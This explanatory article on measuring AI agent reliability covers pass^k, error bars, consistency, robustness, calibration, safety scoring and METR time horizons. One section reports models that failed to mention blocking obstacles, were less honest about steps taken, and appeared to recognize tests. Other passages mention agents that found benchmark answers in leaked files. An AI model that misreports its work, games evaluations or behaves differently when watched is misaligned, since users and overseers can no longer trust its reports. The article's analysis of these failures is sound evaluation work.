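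The simulated customer's errors complicate the comparison between models. Two AI judges reviewed 19,390 of its messages and flagged 6.3% for making an unsupported claim that mattered to the task or for contradicting earlier information. The share was 23.9% in conversations with GPT-5.2 and 1.7% in those with Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of a sample of the flags, so the real rates are probably lower. Still, the customer's errors may have caused some of GPT-5.2's inconsistency.

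In other ways the customer was easier to deal with than a real one, because it stayed cooperative and never changed its mind. On 477 of the 507 tasks, the checker did not assess what the agent told the customer, so an agent could make the right change, describe it wrongly and still pass. Li and colleagues did not pick the tasks to be a representative sample of business work. Most models ran at a medium reasoning setting, and their scores might differ at a higher one.

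### What makes an agent inconsistent

Large gaps between pass@k and pass^k also occur outside customer service. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) used tasks from the OSWorld benchmark to study agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. An agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of the tasks, but in all ten runs on only about 36%. Princeton's *Key Findings*, from a broader study of agent reliability, also reports a substantial gap for every model.

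Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then tested three possible causes: randomness during the run, ambiguous instructions, and plans that change from one run to the next. They changed one thing at a time and compared results over three runs per task.

Removing randomness from the model did not always help. The researchers set the temperature to zero and used software whose results don't depend on batch size. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for the open model OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, also an open model. It fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for an agent built on a small Qwen model.

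Even then, the runs didn't all end the same way. UI-TARS-1.5's pass^3 was lower than its pass rate of 29.0%, and the two would have been equal if its three runs of each task had always had the same result. The remaining variation presumably came from the computer it was operating, where a window may open a moment later than before. Small differences on the screen can matter. When the researchers made cosmetic changes unrelated to the task, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's fell by about four points, which could have been chance, and Kimi K2.5's hardly changed.

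Clearer instructions and feedback had larger effects. The table gives pass^3 for three stronger models:

| Set-up | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, told only that it failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
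| Clarified instructions and a plan from earlier runs, revised once | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

The researchers used the checker's code to rewrite the instructions so that the agent could tell what the checker would accept. Some of the original failures therefore probably came from reasonable readings of a vague request. This kind of inconsistency comes partly from the task, and a user can reduce it by describing the finished work exactly. For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt with clear instructions did slightly better than an attempt with up to five retries and no explanation.

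Telling the agent what it had done wrong gave the best results for Claude and by far the best for Kimi K2.5. But the feedback came from a simulated user with access to the checker's verdict. In practice, someone would have to notice each failure and explain it. Kimi K2.5 therefore scored its 63.4% under close supervision, and comparing that figure with a pass^3 from agents working alone would be misleading.

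Reusing plans had mixed results. In one version, the three open models wrote a plan before starting and followed it in every run. Pass^3 was higher than with ordinary random sampling for OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5, but about the same for the Qwen agent. In another version, a model was given the records of earlier runs, including which had succeeded, and wrote a plan from them. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 61.8% with the first plan and to 65.1% with a revised one. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% with the first plan, then recovered to 66.2% with the revised one. The researchers suspect that Claude often solved tasks by writing code, whose effects the model writing the plans had trouble detecting.

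### How far a single score can move

Most published scores for programming agents come from one run per task, so they depend partly on luck. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of 12 agent configurations ten times and found that the gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent built on DeepSWE-preview scored between 28.8% and 32.4%, so a developer could have run it twice and reported an improvement of more than three points without changing anything.

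Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores steadier. For one agent built on Qwen3-32B, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. A temperature of zero did delay the first difference between two runs of the same task. For a DeepSWE-preview agent, that difference typically came at the 5th token with normal sampling and at the 56th with a temperature of zero, both very early in a run of thousands of tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more, since an early difference has more time to grow, but they didn't test this.

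The number of repetitions a comparison needs depends on how small a gain the tester wants to detect. If s is the standard deviation of a single run's score and d is the true gain, each agent needs roughly

16 × (s / d)²

runs of the whole benchmark. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a gain of 2 points takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes 36. A gain of 10 points usually shows up in a single run.

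Changing the set-up can change the pass rate by far more than this noise. Devstral-2 had a pass rate of 63.5% with a simple set-up that the researchers wrote themselves and 34.9% with another called R2E-Gym. Repeating the runs with only one set-up would not have revealed this gap. A buyer should therefore repeat the runs with the software they plan to use with the model.

### Error bars for runs and for tasks

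For a buyer who wants to predict how an agent will do on other tasks of the same kind, the choice of tasks is a second source of error, besides the luck of each run. Milletarì and Kundu, who also worked on Thinkingbox, separate the two. For N tasks with n runs each,

variance of the pass rate = V_tasks / N + V_runs / (N × n)

V_tasks is the variance of the success probability across tasks, and V_runs is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single run on a task with success probability p. The square root of the total is the standard error, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the score. Adding tasks reduces both terms, while adding runs per task reduces only the second.

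They illustrate this with a simulated benchmark of 20 tasks, each run 20 times, with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The simulated agent passes 48% of runs. Someone who treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would calculate a standard error of 2.5 points and conclude that the true rate lies between about 43% and 53%. The correct standard error is 7.3 points, which gives a range of about 34% to 63%. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would stay at around 7 points, because the benchmark would still contain only 20 tasks.

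On Thinkingbox, the same mistake of treating GPT-6 Astra's 10,140 runs as separate tasks would shrink the standard error of its 58.31% pass rate from 2.03 points to about 0.5. With the correct error bars, the 1.1-point difference between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 is too small to show which has the higher pass rate. It is much clearer that Claude Opus 5 is more consistent, because it passed every run on 241 tasks, compared with 128 for GPT-5.4.

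The formula also helps a tester decide how to use a fixed number of runs. In the simulated example, running 400 different tasks once each would reduce the standard error of the pass rate to 2.5 points. That is the best way to measure the pass rate, but it doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again on any particular task. Measuring pass^8 takes at least eight runs of each task, so 400 runs would cover at most 50 tasks.

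Pass^k also needs error bars. The same two sources of error apply, with each task's pass^k in place of its success probability. Astra's published pass^20 of 46.89% has a 95% interval of 42.6% to 51.2%. For a single task, the usual calculation gives a standard error of zero when every run succeeds, which is too low because the agent may still fail occasionally.

These intervals assume that the tasks are a random sample of the work that matters to the user. Milletarì and Kundu point out that benchmark designers often choose tasks deliberately, and that more runs cannot correct an unrepresentative mix. The intervals also assume that the tasks are unrelated. Fifty variations on the same refund request would provide much less evidence than fifty different requests.

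Comparing two agents is easier when both do the same tasks, because subtracting one agent's success rate from the other's on each task largely cancels out the difficulty of the tasks. Milletarì and Kundu did this with the open model Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on other Thinkingbox tasks. On the bank's help-desk tasks, its pass rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. Each of those rates had a standard error of 3 points or more, but the standard error of the gain was only 1.2 points.

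Across all 507 tasks, the further-trained model's pass rate was about nine points higher. Its pass@20 hardly changed while its pass^20 rose, so the training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do some of the time. The observed success rate went up on 291 tasks, stayed the same on 90 and went down on 126. Only 164 of the changes, in either direction, were too large to attribute easily to chance, so many of the apparent declines may be noise. A company that depends on one of the 126 tasks with lower observed rates would have to run it more times with both versions before switching.

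## Varying the task and checking whether failures show

Running the same task many times shows how much an agent's results vary under fixed conditions, but in daily use conditions change. One customer writes "cancel my subscription" and another writes "end my plan". A search tool times out, or an update changes the dates in a database from 2025-01-15 to Jan 15, 2025. An agent that passes a benchmark task 20 times in a row may still fail when one of these things happens. If it then reports success, the failure may go unnoticed.

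Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested for both problems. These Princeton researchers looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries define reliability, and divided it into four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether identical runs have the same result, follow similar steps and cost about the same |
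| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when wording, tools or data formats change |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm that could do |

The tests covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, so the most recent models are missing. One benchmark was GAIA, whose 165 questions require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, cut from 50 tasks to 26 because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent did every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

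### Consistent success and consistent failure

The study's main consistency measure is outcome consistency. For each task, it takes the share of runs that pass, p, and calculates

(2p − 1)²

Each task counts as 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and as 0 if the agent passes it half the time. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. The all-or-nothing, coin-flip and mixed agents described earlier therefore score 1, 0 and two thirds, although all three have a 50% pass rate. With only five runs per task, the measured score is somewhat too high, because luck makes many tasks look more one-sided than they are. A coin-flip agent would score 0.20 on average rather than 0.

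Unlike pass^k, outcome consistency gives an agent a perfect score on a task it fails every time. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, lists one agent that passes 16.7% of runs and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, and another that passes 66.5% and has an outcome consistency of 0.69. A user can plan around failures that repeat, but some repeated failures come from the test set-up. Princeton found that its GAIA agent had failed every task with an Excel file because a software component was missing.

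An error in the original formula made agents look less consistent than they were. It gave a task zero unless every run ended the same way, so four passes out of five scored the same as an even split. The corrected formula gives four out of five a score of 0.36. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75% when they announced the first version of the study in *New Paper*. The dashboard's scores now range from 0.55 to 0.87, though new models and repairs to the test software may explain some of the change.

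Agents also reach the same result in different ways. The study compares successful runs by the kinds of action they contain and by the order of those actions. On the dashboard, agents score 0.77 to 0.90 for using similar actions but only 0.58 to 0.78 for using them in a similar order. This variation matters to a company that must audit how its agents work. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways of solving a task.

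### Rewording requests and breaking tools

To measure robustness, the researchers changed one thing at a time and calculated

robustness = pass rate with the change / normal pass rate

with a maximum of 1.

Rewording the request had the largest effect. GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways, imitating how people type, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. One GAIA-style question became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" On the dashboard, agents keep 76% to 96% of their normal pass rate when requests are reworded this way. The losses were larger on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tools leave few ways to carry out a request, whereas slightly misreading a GAIA question can lead the agent to run the wrong web search.

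Some of the rewordings also changed the task. One version of the Eiffel Tower question already names Paris, which saves the agent a step. Another of the paper's examples mentions a passenger's three bags but omits that they are checked, so an agent could reasonably book no checked luggage. That example comes from a heavier kind of rewriting that the main results don't use. Anyone who rewords tasks for a test needs to confirm that the right answer is still the same.

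Tool failures seemed to do little harm, but the test was mild. Eight of the 15 agents on the dashboard have a perfect score of 1.00, and the lowest has 0.81. The test software introduced a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, into 20% of tool calls. According to the paper's pseudocode, the software itself then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. An agent would therefore have seen an error on only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). In a task with 20 calls, it would have had about a 35% chance of seeing at least one error.

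Changes in data format also made little difference to most agents. The researchers renamed "flight_number" to "flightNumber", for example, and changed 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM. They point out that real systems also go through larger changes, such as a new version of a tool or a reorganized database, which the study doesn't cover.

A ratio of two pass rates can also hide what happens on individual tasks. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, its robustness is still 1.

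### Easy questions in groups of four

A stricter method is to require success on every version of a task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark from Google, does this with 544 questions that most people find easy. For one question, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related ones. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four questions correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers.

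The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of families on average. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would pass about 61% of families, so the errors must have been concentrated in certain families.

Weaker models did far worse, with the lowest score in the paper's main comparison of 12 models at 18.6%. But all 12 scored at least 98.5% when one success in four tries was enough, so even the weakest could do nearly everything in the exam some of the time.

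The exam targets models' weak points, so these figures don't show how often models fail on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. They also required that a failure look absurd for such a capable model. The exam tests single answers without tools, so it provides little direct evidence about agents.

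Most of the remaining errors involve images. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, including 31% from misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% from miscounting objects. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text. Someone who needs a model to read diagrams therefore has more reason to worry about errors than someone who only sends it text.

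### Calibration and discrimination

An agent that sometimes fails is much easier to use if its user can tell which results to doubt. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that its work was correct. They then checked the agent's calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures.

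To score calibration, the researchers group tasks by stated confidence and find the gap in each group between average confidence and the success rate. They average these gaps, weighted by group size, and subtract the result from 1. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Princeton's *Methodology* counts a tie as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

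A third measure, based on what statisticians call the Brier score, combines the two:

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Suppose three agents each do ten tasks, succeed on eight and fail on two, but state their confidence differently:

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Predictability |
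|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 60% on successes, 20% on failures | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 100% on every task | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The agent that always states 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its user has to check all ten results to find the two bad ones. The agent that states 60% for its successes and 20% for its failures is too pessimistic about its successes, but its user can accept eight results and redo the other two. If a success earns $100 and an undetected failure costs $900, using all ten results unchecked loses $1,000, while using only the eight with higher confidence earns $800.

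Real agents are better at calibration than at discrimination. On the dashboard, calibration ranges from 0.36 to 0.93 and discrimination from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent passes 80.0% of runs but has a discrimination of only 0.54, so its confidence is almost useless for deciding which results to check. The agent with the best discrimination passes 74.6% of runs but may be the better choice for a company that can send doubtful work to a person.

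Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, for most models, picking the results with the highest confidence worked no better than picking at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

A model's stated confidence can depend on the wording of the question, according to a review posted on PREreview of an earlier version of the study. Rabanser and colleagues chose to ask the model for its confidence because most users of commercial models have no access to the models' internal probabilities. Another limit of this method is that the agent gives its rating after finishing the task. A low rating can stop a doubtful report from going out, but it comes too late if the agent has already issued a refund.

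### Whether reliability lagged behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Their overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, pass rates range from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

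Part of this contrast comes from the scales. The agent with the lowest pass rate already has a reliability of 0.69, which leaves much less room for improvement. Reliability lags only a little when the two are compared by how much is left to fix. The bottom-ranked agent for reliability fails 83% of runs and the top-ranked one fails 25%, a reduction of about 70%. The shortfall from perfect reliability is 0.31 for the bottom agent and 0.13 for the top one, a reduction of about 58%.

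The overall score also depends on accuracy more than its designers intended, because many agents are overconfident and their predictability tends to rise with their accuracy. For example, an agent that always states 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its pass rate, as in the last row of the table above. On the dashboard, the correlation between predictability and accuracy is about 0.93. Higher accuracy doesn't automatically raise outcome consistency, which treats success and failure alike, or robustness, which is measured relative to the agent's normal pass rate. At very high pass rates, though, outcome consistency has to be high too.

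Predictability also accounts for more than three quarters of the difference in overall reliability between the top and bottom agents. Without it, the average of consistency and robustness is 0.88 for the top agent and 0.82 for the bottom one, even though their pass rates differ by 58 percentage points. This supports a narrower version of the headline claim, that much more accurate agents are only slightly more consistent and robust. The difference in robustness is small partly because the tests were mild. Even the bottom agent scored 0.92, which left better agents little room to improve.

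In its latest update, Princeton reports that newer models are noticeably more accurate and slightly more reliable on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors. The same update closed several loopholes that had let agents find GAIA's answers in a file on the test computer or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. Copied answers would have raised pass rates, so they may have exaggerated the gap between accuracy and reliability in the earlier results.

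The equal weights have no special justification. A third of the consistency score measures whether the agent takes similar steps, and another third whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. A company that cares only about results could leave both out. The dashboard's top three agents, at 0.87, 0.86 and 0.85, would then be practically tied. Rabanser and colleagues invite users to choose their own weights. The PREreview author strongly recommended the paper for acceptance but wanted more guidance on choosing weights, noting that a financial company would care far more about harmful errors than about varying costs.

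Another concern in the review is that the score may count the same quality twice, for instance if consistent models also tend to be better calibrated. In the dashboard's current figures, the correlation between consistency and predictability is only about 0.4. The overlap between predictability and accuracy is a bigger problem.

The researchers list reasons their pessimism could be wrong. If the current trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also accept that the pattern of failures would stop mattering if failures became rare enough, which they put at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for unsupervised, high-stakes work.

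### How serious the failures are

The overall reliability score leaves out safety, because a good average could hide a rare disaster. To measure safety, the researchers had GPT-4o read the record of each run and look for broken rules. On τ-bench these include refunding the wrong amount, changing a booking without the customer's permission, and skipping an identity check. They then calculated

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

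where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1.

Recent models broke fewer rules than older ones. On the dashboard, the share of tasks with no violation ranges from 67% to 99%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem on τ-bench.

The severity scale is too narrow for estimating losses. Suppose one agent commits eight minor violations in 100 tasks and another commits two serious ones. Both have a safety score of 0.98. If a minor violation costs $100 and a serious one costs $100,000, the first agent has lost its owner $800 and the second $200,000.

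The severity ratings also have problems. The instructions to GPT-4o class exposing personal information as a high-severity error, scored 6 to 8 out of 10, but the formula counts anything up to 8 points as medium at most, which halves its weight. The PREreview author adds that nobody has established how reliable the AI judge is.

### When the agent doesn't report a failure

In September 2026 OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had and hadn't taken, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026).

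The next version had a related problem. In November, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

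The test results may also be too favorable. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report on the models, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model reports more honestly when it recognizes a test, it will leave more out of its reports in real use than it does in tests.

A silent failure usually does more harm than an announced one. If an agent reports that a file is missing, someone can supply the file or do the job by hand. If the agent instead guesses what the file contains and submits a report that looks complete, other people may use the wrong figures for weeks, then have to find the mistake and redo their work.

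The break-even formula can take this into account. Suppose that a share s of failures is silent, that each silent failure costs L, and that each announced one costs A. Then

average cost of a failure = s × L + (1 − s) × A

and this average takes the place of L in the earlier formula. With a gain of $100 per success, a loss of $900 per silent failure and a cost of $50 per announced one, the results are:

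| Share of failures that are silent | Average cost of a failure | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50 | 33% |
| 20% | $220 | 69% |
| 80% | $730 | 88% |
| 100% | $900 | 90% |

With these costs, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and reports every failure earns an average of $85 per task, while one that succeeds 95% of the time and reports no failures earns $50. A large share of failures can be silent. In the Thinkingbox tests described earlier, 81% of failed runs ended normally after the agent had tried to change at least one record.

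Silent failures also make the successful work harder to use. If an agent succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and reports 15 of its 20 failures, it presents 85 results as finished, and 94% of them are correct. If it reports none of its failures, it presents all 100 results as finished and only 80% are correct, so the user has more results to check and more errors to find.

An agent could avoid silent failures by reporting a problem on every task. A tester therefore has to count both the failed runs that the agent presents as finished and the successful runs in which it reports a nonexistent problem. A checker that looks only at the final files or database can't supply either number, so someone also has to compare its verdict with what the agent told the user.

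## Reading success by task length at 50%, 80% and higher

METR's time horizon relates success to task length because repeating or rewording a benchmark's tasks doesn't change its mix of short and long ones. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success, but many uses need 95% or 99%. A prospective user therefore has to judge how much they can infer about those higher levels from the curve used to calculate the two published horizons.

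### How METR calculates a horizon

METR starts with tasks of very different lengths. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Another, working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and writing a program to do it, takes 56 minutes. The longest take a day or more.

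METR then hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and times them on the tasks. It gives them the same instructions as the agent and asks them to work as fast as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. If METR has no successful human time for a task, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.

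Next, the agent attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the agent's 50% horizon, then

success probability = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^slope)

The probability of success is modeled as a logistic (S-shaped) function of the logarithm of task length, so going from one minute to two has the same effect on the odds of success as going from one hour to two. The odds are (h / t)^slope, where t is the task length and h is the length at which the probability of success is 50%. With a slope of 1, the odds halve whenever the task length doubles, and with a larger slope they fall faster.

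METR picks the values of h and the slope that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore has four times the influence of a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times.

Solving the curve for t gives the horizon at any reliability level p:

horizon at level p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/slope)

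At 50%, the bracket equals 1 and the result is h. At 80%, the bracket equals one quarter.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, and the agent usually finishes much sooner than a person would. METR doesn't count many small jobs as one long task, so it treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The people METR times are new to the project, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time.

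### Claude Opus 4.5 as an example

In December 2025 METR published results for Claude Opus 4.5. The model's time horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

The 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long as the 80% horizon, which gives the curve a slope of ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.58. On this curve, each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by a third. The agent would pass about 71% of runs on one-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour ones.

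The same curve gives horizons of about 7 minutes at 90%, 2 minutes at 95% and 7 seconds at 99%. The last figures are extrapolations and depend heavily on the shape of the curve. The table compares three curves that pass through METR's 50% and 80% figures for Opus 4.5. One is the ordinary logistic curve. Another never rises above 99.5%, which allows for occasional failures on even the easiest tasks. The third, a Cauchy curve, allows for many more failures on easy tasks.

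| Reliability level | Logistic | Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min | 27 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 7 min | 7 min | 1.4 min |
| 95% | 2 min | 1.7 min | 0.3 seconds |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 2 seconds | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 0.1 seconds | never | practically zero |

When METR compared several curves, the Cauchy curve was not among the best at predicting new results. But even the two logistic curves, which nearly agree at 90%, differ by a factor of three at 99%. A tenth of a second is too short for any useful work, so the 99.9% row mainly shows that the formula stops being meaningful somewhere above 95%.

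The 50% figure for Opus 4.5 is uncertain. METR's 95% interval ran from 1 hour and 50 minutes to about 21 hours. METR computes such intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and runs from its data and refitting the curve to each sample. In January 2026, it expanded its task set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The new estimate was 5 hours and 20 minutes, with an interval from just under 3 hours to about 12 hours.

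### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons. The gap later seemed to widen. The table uses METR's figures as published at the time, and tdo (2025) gives the o3 and GPT-5 figures in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts.

| Model | Published | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Slope |
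|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | about 10 | about 0.6 |

Between o3 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon rose by only seven minutes. By these figures, a company that needed 80% reliability would have gained little from eight months of new models. The 80% horizon then more than doubled with Opus 4.6, though METR had changed its tasks in between.

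The 80% horizon has since risen further. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. When METR added this model to its record in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. If the model's 50% horizon was 16 hours or more, it was at least four times the 80% horizon, so it is unclear whether the gap between the two had narrowed.

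Part of the widening came from a mistake in METR's calculation, which until March 2026 included a penalty on steep slopes that made every curve a little too flat. In a note that month on its modelling choices, METR reported that removing the penalty had reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The penalty had also generally made 80% horizons too short. The December figures for Opus 4.5 predate the correction, so the model's true slope was probably steeper than 0.58.

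### How failures on easy tasks flatten the curve

The larger problem is that agents sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and a logistic curve predicts very few such failures. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the curve predicts 99.9% success on one-minute tasks if the slope is 1, and 98% if the slope is 0.6.

METR's fitting method heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. The penalty for each run is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to the actual outcome. A failure adds 0.7 if the curve predicted a 50% chance of success, and 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%. If the curve predicts 99.9% on a group of easy tasks and the agent passes 90% of its runs, the average penalty is 0.69 per run, no better than if the curve had predicted 50%. A prediction of 90% would lower it to 0.33.

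The best-fitting curve is therefore flatter than one fitted only to the longer tasks would be. The flatter curve predicts lower success on short tasks and higher success on very long ones, which shortens the 80% horizon and lengthens the 50% horizon. Results on tasks lasting several days would limit this effect, but none of METR's tasks at the time took more than 30 hours.

METR tested the effect by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. The 50% horizon fell this much only for Opus 4.6, probably because that model was closest to the limit of what the tasks could measure.

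Several other curves and fitting methods were about as reasonable as the standard one. Using them lowered the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR compared the alternatives by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and checking how well it predicted the omitted results. A logistic curve with one slope for all models gave the best predictions.

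METR's figures imply that this shared slope is about 0.84. It makes a considerable difference for Opus 4.6:

| Reliability level | Opus 4.6 with its own slope | Opus 4.6 with the shared slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 h | 8 h 20 min |
| 80% | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 36 min |
| 90% | 18 min | 36 min |
| 99% | 19 seconds | 2 min |

With the shared slope, the ratio of the 50% to the 80% horizon is about 5, as it was in March 2025. So the apparent doubling of the gap may come largely from estimating each model's slope from too little data. The models' true slopes may still differ, since a shared slope can predict better simply because the individual estimates are too noisy to be useful.

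The standard curve is probably too pessimistic for someone who needs 80% or 90% reliability on fairly short tasks. Whether it is too pessimistic at 99% is harder to say, because a steeper curve predicts almost no failures on the easiest tasks, and agents do occasionally fail those.

### Task times, small numbers and cheating

The human times that define the horizontal axis are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' own estimates are within a factor of four. In the January 2026 set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that were eight hours or longer.

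Errors of this size don't simply cancel out. The tasks with the longest estimated times probably have them partly because someone overestimated, which makes the best agents' 50% horizons too long. METR's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30% and raises the 80% horizons by about 20%. The reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%, and the increase could be as large as 50%.

METR uses only the times of successful attempts, which has the opposite effect. People who ran out of time or gave up might have needed much longer, so the successful times can make a task look shorter than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another,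 the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation.

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed are a very small and biased sample of its researchers' peers. This is a reason to distrust statements such as "this agent can do four-hour jobs". It matters less when comparing two agents on the same tasks, because both are measured against the same human times.

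A few tasks can also change a model's measured horizon. Most of METR's tasks are private, and when it left out the public ones, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had passed between none and half of its runs, while Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate.

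*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the published interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit is high because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to show the task length at which it stops succeeding. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

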